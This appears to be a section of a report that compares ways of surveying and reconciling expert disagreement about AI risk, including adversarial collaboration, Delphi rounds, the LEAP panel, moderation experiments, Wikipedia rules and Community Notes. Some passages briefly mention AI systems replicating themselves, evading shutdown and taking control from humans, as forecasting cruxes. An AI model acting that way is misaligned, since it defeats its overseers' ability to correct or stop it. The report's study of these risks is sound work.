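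Adversarial collaboration may be unable to resolve some disputes about AI risk. Heterodox Academy's *The Adversarial Collaboration Method for Research and Scholarship* advises that the method suits questions that evidence could answer, and probably works less well when the parties disagree about what counts as valid evidence. For example, a laboratory experiment on shutdown avoidance cannot settle how much weight a five-step theoretical argument deserves.

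### Who forecast the near future better

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The clearest finding in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* is that almost everyone had underestimated AI. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across this and three tests of language models, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%.

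Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because the experts had been even more over-optimistic about green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that continued the existing trend. Participants' accuracy also had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. The results therefore do not support the conclusion that the experts are also closer to the truth about extinction.

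One wave of progress in language models could push up all four AI results, so they are not independent tests either. They count against any sceptical argument that relies on slow progress. But the sceptics of 2023 already expected very capable AI this century, and most of their case concerned what such AI would do once it existed. In the collaboration, questions about what AI would be able to do were mostly weak cruxes. Faster progress than expected has therefore not settled the argument.

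### How other adversarial collaborations ended

Scientists in other fields have worked with their opponents for decades, usually to design an experiment together. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 people from 13 such projects. About 34% said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said there was no change, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated.

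Fifteen of the 22 AI forecasters also changed their numbers for reasons other than a typing error, so these scientists were not clearly more open to persuasion. The gap between the opposing groups of forecasters still remained very large. The share of people who change their minds is therefore a poor guide to whether they end up closer together.

Nobody in the survey said that the results had favoured their opponent's theory over their own, and five complained that their opponent had not moved far enough. The survey also leaves out abandoned collaborations, because nobody who had abandoned one replied. Still, 27 of the 29 respondents said they would do it again, nine of them with reservations. Most rated the work better than their other research, and none rated it worse.

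Isch and colleagues report that participants valued a neutral arbiter whom both sides trusted. The AI project's moderators, however, belonged to the team that designed and analysed the study. Some newer projects also use AI, as Mellers, Yuan and colleagues do in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*.

The scientists had a great advantage over the AI forecasters because they could collect new data. Two psychologists who disagree about memory can run an experiment and look at the result together. The forecasters were predicting events over the rest of the century and could not test their predictions by experiment, so they mostly exchanged arguments that at least one side already knew.

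### A map of the disagreement

When opponents keep their views, they can still agree on a description of where they differ. From the 2023 results, an assessment body could write something like this:

Both groups expect AI to outperform people at most economically valuable mental work by 2100. They disagree about how soon such systems could take control from humans and how often the systems would develop goals that lead to extinction. Concerned participants would worry less if evaluators found no AI able to replicate itself and evade shutdown by 2030, and sceptics would worry more if evaluators found one.

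That passage is more informative for a minister than the statement in Bengio's 2025 report that some experts consider loss of control likely and others consider it implausible, because it gives reasons and includes an observation to wait for. It also shows which research could help. Better tests for dangerous abilities might persuade some people on both sides, while more work on AI and economic growth would persuade few of them.

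The organisers showed participants the results where they could and took suggestions on how to interpret the disagreement. This is some evidence that both sides would accept the organisers' account of the disagreement as fair, though participants' signatures would be stronger evidence.

The map covers only the participants, whom the organisers chose because they disagreed strongly, so it does not represent expert opinion as a whole. The forecasts date from the spring of 2023. The institute has since turned to repeated surveys of a larger expert panel, which can update the numbers but give each participant less time to argue. The collaboration took roughly 1,200 hours of participants' time, if the medians are typical. A panel that drafts a report in three months could do this for only one or two topics, such as loss of control, by asking its most and least worried members to write out each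 other's case and correct what the other side wrote before publication.

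## Anonymous rounds and repeated expert surveys

Few experts can spare eight weeks for an adversarial collaboration, but many will fill in a questionnaire. Two large projects have used questionnaires to survey experts about AI risk. In a Delphi study published in June 2026, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three anonymous rounds. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute has asked several hundred experts for forecasts roughly every month since June 2025.

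### What anonymous feedback can do

A junior researcher may hesitate to contradict a famous professor in a meeting. In a Delphi study, she sees the other experts' answers and reasons but not who they are, so she can judge the reasons on their merits. The rounds can also clear up disagreements that arise because people read a question differently. If one expert counts only deaths as a catastrophe and another also counts financial losses, their written reasons should reveal the difference, and both can then answer the same question.

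Showing experts the group's answers between rounds can cause false convergence, in which answers move closer together although nobody has learned anything. Someone who chose 2 and sees that most people chose 4 may move to 4 because she doubts herself or wants to be finished. She can still feel pressure to agree with the majority even when anonymity protects her from pressure by a professor on the panel. The spread of answers can also narrow because people with unusual views get tired of explaining themselves and leave.

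### Who rated the 24 risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, recruited experts through database invitations, recommendations from existing participants, an open application form, and professional networks. Of the 826 people they reached through the database and recommendations, 163 took part. The other two-fifths of the panel presumably came through the form and the networks. Anyone with two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions qualified.

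The panellists came from 37 countries, but 79% of those whose region is known were from Europe or North America. Nine worked for leading AI companies and twelve for governments. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do.

Each panellist rated the severity of only those risks they claimed to know about, so 163 people rated the lack of transparency in AI systems but only 34 rated environmental harm. This kept out uninformed guesses, but people who specialise in a danger also tend to take it seriously. When all the experts could choose their three greatest concerns from the full list, overreliance on AI ranked eighth, compared with twentieth in the specialists' severity ratings. Only 27% of the experts' lists included weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice.

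The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence how they collected, analysed or reported the data. Two of the paper's 188 authors work for the bank, but neither was on the core team of five that ran the study.

Many of the other authors were panellists who could comment on the manuscript before putting their names to it, which is better evidence of acceptance than most surveys offer. But more than 80 of the 272 experts did not become authors, and some of them may have disagreed with the paper's interpretation of the results.

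### What "catastrophe" meant

For each risk, panellists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it could cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming companies and governments take "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures.

| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic measures |
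|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, the average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic measures, it stayed above 10% for five of them and was at least 5% for all 24.

These numbers are less startling given how broadly the scale defines catastrophe. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion, or a global loss of privacy. One panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic, even in a future that was good for society overall.

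Other panellists put the catastrophic threshold at $20 billion a year, presumably because they had spread the $100 billion over five years. One of them argued that AI-assisted scams already cost more than that, which would mean the catastrophe has already begun. A panellist who pictured a single terrible event would be answering a different question, but the published average combines both kinds of answer.

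Saeri and colleagues had tried to prevent this. They first set the threshold at $10 billion, then raised it after a trial run because some risks already caused more damage than that each year. The change left a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic", so a loss of $50 billion fit neither category.

The 18-of-24 result is also an average and does not show that the experts agreed. Saeri and colleagues did not apply their consensus rule to severity because such rules do not suit answers spread over five levels. They report that experts differed sharply on how likely the worst outcomes were, and they warn that the percentages describe beliefs rather than measured frequencies. Yet they conclude that the findings call for "urgent, concrete action rather than further delay". A government could accept every number in the study and still reject that conclusion, so an assessment body that uses the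 numbers should leave the conclusion out.

### The consensus rule on 100 invented answers

Saeri and colleagues did test for consensus on who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. Panellists rated seven kinds of actor, such as AI developers, governments and users, on a scale from 1 to 5.

According to the main text, a rating reached consensus if at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. The supplement gives the second threshold as 50%, and the captions give only the 90% condition. Three invented sets of 100 answers, each with a median of 4, show that the difference matters.

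| | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Chose 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Chose 3 | 10 | 15 | 27 |
| Chose 4 | 62 | 55 | 40 |
| Chose 5 | 20 | 22 | 25 |
| Within one point of the median | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| Consensus under the main text's rule? | Yes | No | No |
| Consensus under the supplement's rule? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Consensus under the captions' rule? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

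In Set C, 60 of the 100 people chose something other than the median, which would still count as consensus under the captions' rule.

The rule also helps to explain why experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings where the median was 5 ("extremely vulnerable"), but only 14% of those where it was 3 ("moderately vulnerable"). Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable.

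Part of this gap is arithmetic. The median can be 5 only if more than half the panel chose 5, so such a rating always passes the supplement's 50% test. A median of 3 can occur without any agreement. If 20 people choose each of the five answers, the median is 3, or "moderately vulnerable", although only 20 of the 100 chose 3 and only 60 are within one point of it. The 90% condition instead favors a median of 3, because three of the five possible answers are within one point of 3 and only two are within one point of 5. How much of the gap reflects real agreement depends partly on which version of the rule produced the figures.

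More rounds would not settle every disagreement. Saeri and colleagues consider the disagreement about vulnerability mostly factual and the disagreement about responsibility mostly a matter of values. Better data on fraud would not, for example, answer the panellist who continued to rate governments and regulators as "minimally responsible" for AI-enabled fraud. The panellist argued that the job of these bodies is to hold others responsible, and that nobody blames judges for the crimes that come before them.

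### Whether the rounds changed minds

Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds. Saeri and colleagues have made the data public, but in their text they do not describe the other 58 or state how far the answers moved between rounds. This is a serious omission in a Delphi study, because readers need to know whether the panel agreed from the start or came to agree after seeing the majority's view.

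The written comments show that some experts changed their ratings and others did not. One expert raised the rating for schools' vulnerability to risks from interacting AI systems from "minimally" to "highly" after reading other people's comments, and explained how such systems could leak pupils' records. Another still rated every kind of actor as at least highly vulnerable to false information, while admitting that this "may not be consensus". The first expert's explanation suggests persuasion, but people who change their ratings to conform can usually give a reason too.

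A panel can appear to reach consensus because some members leave, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose the eight people who chose 1 or 2 in Set B leave, along with two who chose 3. Of the 90 who remain, 55 (61%) chose the median and all are within one point of it, so Set B now passes the strictest version of the rule. Saeri and colleagues may have avoided this problem. The sample sizes they report match the full panel of 272, which suggests that they kept the earlier answers of people who left.

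The team also filled in each person's previous answers at the start of a new round. This made it easy for panellists to keep their answers, which would have reduced conformity but could also leave misreadings uncorrected. Even after three rounds, some panellists took "AI welfare" to mean harm to AI systems and others harm to people, and the team left the topic out of its main charts.

Organisers could separate persuasion from conformity by showing a random half of the panel only the written reasons and the other half only the ratings. If the people who saw only the ratings changed their own ratings just as much, the reasons probably had little effect.

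### A panel that does not have to agree

The Forecasting Research Institute publishes the spread of forecasts from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) and later repeats some of the questions, but it does not try to bring the members to a consensus. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys, or "waves", in which 339 experts took part: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

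Experts receive about $2,000 for a full year and can win prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, far less than the 80 hours the median sceptic spent on the 2023 adversarial collaboration, but enough to answer five or six questions with written reasons.

About 28% of the experts who accepted the invitation had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues gave the underrepresented groups more weight, and this barely changed the results. But weighting cannot correct for traits that nobody recorded, such as a dislike of forecasting.

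The four kinds of expert gave similar forecasts, so most of the disagreement was within professions rather than between them. An assessment body with one seat for each profession could therefore miss much of the range of opinion.

Murphy and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in forecasts comes from disagreement and how much from each expert's own uncertainty. They used a standard formula:

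total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' averages.

Suppose one expert expects AI to assist with 10% of working hours in 2030 and another expects 30%, and each forecast has a standard deviation of 10 points. The variance within each forecast is 10², or 100. The two expected values are each 10 points from their midpoint of 20%, so the variance between the forecasts is also 100, and disagreement between the experts accounts for half of the total variance.

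LEAP's actual results are close to this example. Across all questions where experts could express uncertainty, 49% of the variation came from each expert's own uncertainty and 51% from differences between experts. If discussion brought everyone to the same central forecast but left them as unsure as before, about half the variation would remain. Summary writers who report only that "experts disagree" leave out each expert's doubt about their own forecast.

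### The 2026 waves on timelines and major risks

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from its first wave about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale of technologies where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. According to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the 264 people in those groups who answered both times stayed within one point of their earlier forecast.

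The same wave covered artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined it as a commercial system that outperforms a highly skilled professional at 90% or more of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they would, the median forecast year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

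The next wave, in May and June, covered major risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a global catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Panellists gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

| Median expert's chance of an AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
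| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An assessment body could use this format. If two experts accept both rows but differ on the overall risk, they disagree about how fast AI will progress, not how dangerous a given speed would be. The body could then report that disagreement and track how fast AI improves.

Panellists also estimated the chance of a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70%, and the median member of the public at 35%. Experts gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031. If that figure assumes the event happens by 2050, as the institute's explanation suggests, the chance by 2031 is roughly 0.62 × 0.25, or 15%.

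The Delphi panel put the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks alone at 21% by late 2030. It used the same dollar threshold as LEAP but required a million deaths instead of 50. Two large groups of AI experts are unlikely to differ this much on substance, so much of the difference probably comes from the questions. LEAP asked about a single event, while some Delphi panellists added up years of ordinary losses, and the Delphi scale also counted harms such as the collapse of democracy. The Delphi figure is also a mean, which a few very high answers can pull up, whereas LEAP's figures are medians.

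### Forecasts of a vote, reported as probabilities

The institute can reward accuracy only if it can score the answers, and nobody can measure objectively whether AI progress has been "slow", "moderate" or "rapid". In the first wave of its survey, it therefore described three scenarios and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each one best matched reality. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. Murphy and colleagues published the results on 10 November 2025 and described this as the average expert seeing a 23% chance of that scenario.

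A share of votes is not a probability. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 30% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it does not, she expects 10% to choose it anyway. Her answer depends on how she reads the question:

- 30%, if she gives her own probability of rapid progress
- 10%, if she gives the share of votes she thinks most likely
- 34%, if she gives the share she expects on average, which is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 10%

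The Forecasting Research Institute had announced the panel in *Introducing LEAP*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A reader there spotted the mistake within days but could not persuade the institute. A second reader took up the argument and succeeded. By early December, the institute had corrected both the report and the post to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

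The institute defended the question itself, because forecasts of the panel's later verdict can be scored, and noted that its main findings had other support. That is fair, but the new wording does not correct the answers already given. At least one superforecaster on the panel said he had misread the question, and nobody knows how many others did.

People also interpreted the scenarios differently. The reader who found the mistake thought even the slow scenario was far too ambitious for 2030, while some panellists told the institute that it had already come true. If interpretations vary this much, the percentages people gave are hard to compare.

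A milder version of the mistake has since appeared in the institute's 2026 heading on AGI. The heading gives the median forecast as AGI will "occur by 2050", but the panellists were asked when most of them would agree that it exists. The text below the heading describes the question correctly.

Precise questions can also miss what readers care about. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

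The institute still deserves credit for publishing the exact question, which let two outsiders find the mistake and get it corrected in about three weeks. Readers of the UN panel's report could not have done the same, because they cannot see its drafts.

### How the forecasts have turned out

By May 2026, AI had matched one of LEAP's forecasts years early and nearly matched another. The programming forecast below comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

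| Question | Median expert | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a test of hard programming problems | 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software tasks that AI completes with 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |

The programming result is less dramatic than it looks. One reader noted that earlier models had together already solved three of the fifteen problems, so the new model's five added only two. The forecast of task length is more informative, because the panellists knew that the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Less than three weeks later, a new model had achieved more than four-fifths of the increase they expected by the end of the year.

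The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports how likely experts on the LEAP panel thought AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Mathematicians had solved only one of these seven famous problems when the experts answered, between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance. A quarter of the experts gave less than 30%, and another quarter gave more than 81%.

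The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. If an event happens, a forecast of 60% scores 0.4², or 0.16, a forecast of 30% scores 0.49, and a forecast of 81% scores about 0.04. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever the outcome.

But that score does not account for timing. An expert who spreads her 60% probability evenly over the years to 2040 gives each year a chance of only about 4%. A proof in the first year should surprise her, yet she gets the same score as she would for a proof in 2039.

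LEAP's experts underestimated AI progress, as did both groups in the 2022 tournament. Murphy and colleagues stress that most of their experts expected much slower progress than the leaders of AI companies did. Those leaders' commercial interest in high expectations is a good reason to check their forecasts, but a panel that has tended to underestimate progress should not discard those forecasts for that reason alone.

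The average of many forecasts is usually more accurate than a typical forecast because guesses that are too high partly cancel out guesses that are too low. A larger panel therefore does not help when everyone errs in the same direction. Anonymity does not help either, since an expert can underestimate AI just as easily in private.

Assessment bodies should therefore report the upper end of the experts' range as well as the median. On the programming test, a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030, which already looks more realistic than the median expert's 33%. A summary that gave only the median would have left out these higher forecasts.

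Forecasters who correctly expect fast progress may still be wrong about catastrophe. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. LEAP offers a better test because the institute can check whether the panel's most accurate forecasters on AI expect more or fewer catastrophes than the rest.

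## Moderators, editing rules and AI mediators

The organisers of a repeated survey decide what experts see between rounds, and the moderator of a live discussion has similar power. Wikipedia and the social network X rely on written rules for much of what a moderator would do, and researchers have begun to use language models for some of it. People often prefer moderated exchanges, but there is much less evidence that moderation brings them closer to the truth.

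### What a human moderator changes

Moderators are supposed to stop talkative people from dominating and to draw out quiet ones. Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, tested what happens when moderators also take sides. Their subjects were 107 political science students who decided in 2007 how their own course would be graded. The students talked in groups of about five and then cast binding votes, without knowing they were in an experiment. Spada and Vreeland randomly gave some groups a neutral moderator and others a moderator who argued for one of the options.

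With neutral moderators, 17% of the students voted for the less popular writing requirement. When the moderator argued for it, support was about 20 percentage points higher. In a second vote, on exams, support for the popular format was about 20 points lower when moderators argued for the less popular one. These moderators gave reasons as well as stating a preference, so it is unclear whether the students were swayed by the arguments or by the moderators' authority.

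Moderators can influence outcomes even when they haven't been told to push a view. Spada and Vreeland cite a national consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe in which differences between moderators accounted for over a third of the variation in outcomes. They also cite a laboratory experiment in which moderators who seemed more expert were more persuasive. This is awkward for discussions of AI risk, because anyone who knows the subject well enough to moderate probably has a view on it.

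A moderator who raises both sides may still leave an audience leaning one way. In March 2026, Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and others. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

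*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% bracket to the 60–80% bracket.

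| How much they already knew | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Before the event, people's estimates did not correlate significantly with how much they knew, but afterwards those who knew less were more worried. The event moved the audience towards Soares's view and also opened a gap between newcomers and experts, although ten experts are too few to tell us much about experts in general.

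The study had no control group, the speaker and the moderator wrote it, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Even so, newcomers at Harvard moved by 12 points in an hour, while the median sceptic in the 2023 adversarial collaboration barely moved in eight weeks. Results from public events are not a reliable guide to how a panel of specialists will react.

Nobody knows the right answer to Soares's question, so the survey cannot show whether the audience became more accurate. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, used a task that had a best answer. They asked 281 groups of five to choose which of three fictional cities should host a sporting event. One city was clearly the best on the full set of 30 facts, but each member received a selection that favoured another city. A group could find the best city only by pooling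 what its members knew.

Some groups had no moderator, some saw a written reminder to share information, some had a sixth participant as moderator, and some had the language model GPT-4o in that role.

| Moderator | Every member shared a new fact | Would have picked the best city by adding up the points they mentioned | Picked the best city |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 60% | 31% |
| Written reminder | 44% | 48% | 21% |
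| Human | 47% | 47% | 30% |
| AI | 61% | 63% | 23% |

Groups with the AI moderator mentioned about three more facts than groups without a moderator. The AI named individual members in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human moderators, and this may have embarrassed quiet members into contributing. But the extra facts did not lead to better decisions, and the differences in the last column are small enough to be due to chance. Members seem to have given too much weight to facts about the city they had favoured from the start.

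The human moderators were ordinary participants with brief instructions, so trained professionals might do better. The comparison of decisions was also exploratory, because Alsobay and colleagues designed the experiment to measure how many facts people shared.

A panel on AI risk faces a similar problem when a biologist, a security specialist and a developer's employee each hold different evidence. A moderator can get them to share all of it, but they may still weigh it according to the opinions they arrived with. It might help if they agreed on what each piece of evidence supports before anyone stated a conclusion.

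Some ways of organising a discussion improve accuracy, even without a moderator. In an experiment described by Conversational Leadership, a website on group discussion, 5,180 people in a live crowd answered general-knowledge questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They first answered alone, then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of four group answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. Groups also estimate better when someone tells them to break a problem into parts. A moderator who supplies a good method may therefore help more than one who only shares out speaking time.

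### How Wikipedia editors settle wording

Wikipedia has no chair, and anyone can edit most of its pages. A set of rules keeps the articles coherent. The best-known rule requires a neutral point of view, and editors cannot waive it even by unanimous agreement. This rule has three main consequences for articles on disputed subjects.

- Editors state uncontested facts plainly, without adding "according to".
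- They attribute seriously contested claims to the people who make them.
- They give each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. Its popularity among editors or the public does not count.

Both international AI assessments would need changes to meet these rules. The UN panel would have to say who claims that deepfakes have heavily influenced elections and who disputes it. Bengio's 2025 report would have to indicate the prominence of each of its three views on loss of control.

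A drawback of the rule on prominence is that it favours established opinion. Under Wikipedia's policy, someone who can prove a theory that almost nobody believes should publish the proof elsewhere. That is sensible for an encyclopedia. But an assessment body that allocated space by prominence could have neglected an outcome that governments needed to prepare for. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, even the experts thought AI unlikely to reach the gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad by 2025, so such a body would have given that possibility little space.

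The rules also lead editors to argue partly about the sources instead of the claim itself. Editors may use a biased source, such as a company's account of its own safety tests, if they balance it against others, but they must not add their own analysis. If the company's tests are the only ones, editors have no other results to balance against its account.

Wikipedia editors who disagree about wording first argue on the article's talk page, which anyone can read. If that fails, they can open a request for comment. Other editors join the discussion, and a neutral editor then reads it and makes a final decision. *rfc.sql* (Im, 2018) is a dataset of 7,316 such requests. MIT News reported that about a third went unresolved, for reasons including excessive bickering and poorly worded arguments.

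The editor who closes a request has some of the authority that Bengio has over his report, but only over one question, on which the editor has not taken a side. If an assessment body's members deadlocked over a paragraph on loss of control, they could similarly ask a scientist from another field, who had no part in drafting it, to read both cases and publish a ruling with reasons. The body would need to oblige someone to give that ruling, because a third of the requests went unresolved.

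#### Politically mixed teams

Opponents who edit an article together may improve it. Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019), in *The wisdom of polarized crowds*, found that balanced teams of left-leaning and right-leaning editors produced better Wikipedia articles than politically uniform teams. The study covered 232,000 pages and more than 600,000 contributors, according to UChicago News' *Politically polarized teams produce better work, analysis of Wikipedia finds*. The effect was strongest for articles on politics but also appeared for social issues and science.

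In an earlier version of the study, *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2017), the researchers inferred each editor's politics, on a scale from −1 to +1, from how much they had written in articles about American conservatism and American liberalism. A team's polarisation was the variance of its members' scores. One extra unit of polarisation multiplied the odds of a higher quality grade by about 19 for political articles and by about 2 for the other subjects.

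The figure of 19 is less impressive than it sounds because it describes a whole unit of variance, which is the difference between a team whose members all have the same score and one split evenly between the two extremes. Across all editors of political articles, the variance was only 0.04. If the regression used the same scale, a difference of 0.04 between two teams would raise the odds by about 12%, since 18.57 to the power of 0.04 is 1.12.

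The quality grades also did not measure accuracy, because the algorithm that assigned them assessed the articles' content without checking whether the statements were true. Its grades matched human graders' verdicts 63% of the time. Editors chose which articles to edit, so those willing to work with opponents may have been better editors.

The talk pages suggest why mixed teams might do well. Members of these teams argued at greater length but with less abuse, concentrated on fewer topics, and cited Wikipedia's policies more often. Editors who challenged a like-minded group alone had a harder time, and those conflicts often ended in bans. An assessment body that appoints a single sceptic to a panel of worried members, or the reverse, may recreate this situation. Appointing several dissenters would probably work better, although American party politics is only a rough guide to opinions on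 AI.

### The rating model behind Community Notes

X relies on arithmetic where Wikipedia relies on argument. Volunteers write short notes to correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. The programme began in 2021 as Birdwatch and had over 133,000 contributors by November 2023, according to *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025). No editor decides which notes appear under a post. A statistical model looks for notes that please people who usually disagree, by predicting every rating as a sum of four parts:

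predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The rater term is high for people who are generous to all notes. Raters do not declare their viewpoint, so the model estimates it from which other raters they usually agree with. When a rater and a note lean the same way, the product of their viewpoints is positive and accounts for some of the rater's approval. The note term is the approval that the other terms do not account for, and X shows the note if this term passes a threshold.

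Suppose a post states that experts expect AI to destroy humanity by 2030, and three people write notes.

- Note A calls the post propaganda by doomsayers.
- Note B states that the median expert in a 2026 survey gave a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, assuming rapid progress.
- Note C adds to Note B that forecasters have tended to underestimate AI.

A rating is 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the overall mean be 0.5, every rater term zero and the threshold 0.4. People worried about AI have a viewpoint of +1 and sceptics −1. The note term is then the average of the two camps' ratings, minus 0.5, and the note's viewpoint is half the difference between the two camps' ratings.

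| | Worried raters' average | Sceptics' average | Note's viewpoint | Note term | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | No |
| Note B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Note C | 1 | 0.7 | +0.15 | 0.35 | No |

For Note A, the model predicts 0.5 + 0 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 for a sceptic and 0.5 + 0 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 for a worried rater. The raters' viewpoints explain the ratings completely, so the note term stays at 0. Even if 90 of the 100 raters were sceptics, making 90% of the ratings favourable, the note would still fail, whereas a simple majority vote would have published it.

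Note C shows the drawback of this protection. Its extra sentence is true and helps readers interpret the 1%, but 30% of the sceptics dislike it, which is enough to block the note. With these numbers, either camp can block a note if more than a fifth of its members object. The climate panel's delegates can similarly keep true statements out of a summary. The rule also doesn't protect against errors that both camps share. X's real model estimates all the terms together from a huge number of ratings, and it probably picks up a general political divide, so it might not detect a split over AI risk at all.

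*Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) cites studies in which crowds checked facts about as accurately as experts, and others in which people across the political spectrum trusted community notes more than labels from professional fact-checkers. But note writers often cite those fact-checkers, so the more trusted notes are partly based on professional work.

Few inaccurate posts receive notes. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined posts that users had asked to have checked. The share with a displayed note ranged from 1.9% in sports to 5.1% in technology, although inaccurate posts got notes more often than accurate ones on every topic. Depending on the topic, 49% to 58% of the posts were accurate. So even if every note in technology had gone to an inaccurate post, at most about one in eight inaccurate technology posts would have had one.

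AI is starting to write notes as well. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that AI writers increase speed, get more notes to readers and make better use of raters' time. People still do the rating, so their attention is the scarce resource. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) warns that raters' reluctance to put in effort could undermine the programme. Checking a note about a celebrity's age takes seconds, but checking one about a model's ability to evade shutdown might require reading a long technical report.

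An assessment body could use the same idea on its own drafts. Members would have to state their views at the start, because forty people are too few for a model to infer viewpoints reliably. Each member would then rate every important sentence, and the secretariat would publish the average rating from the more worried half of the panel and from the less worried half. The sentences that only one half accepted would form a record of dissent, and readers could see how widely the panel agreed on claims described as "broad consensus".

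### The Habermas Machine and its successors

The note-rating model can only select from texts that people or programs have already written. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., October 2024) describes an AI mediator that drafts the common text itself. The mediator is called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part in the experiments, in which small groups discussed subjects such as Brexit, immigration, the minimum wage and childcare.

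1. Each participant wrote down an opinion.
2. One language model drafted possible group statements, and a second predicted how far the participants would endorse them.
3. Participants ranked the statements and wrote criticisms.
4. The system produced revised statements, and a final ranking decided the winner.

Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The researchers also tested the system with a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to reflect the British population.

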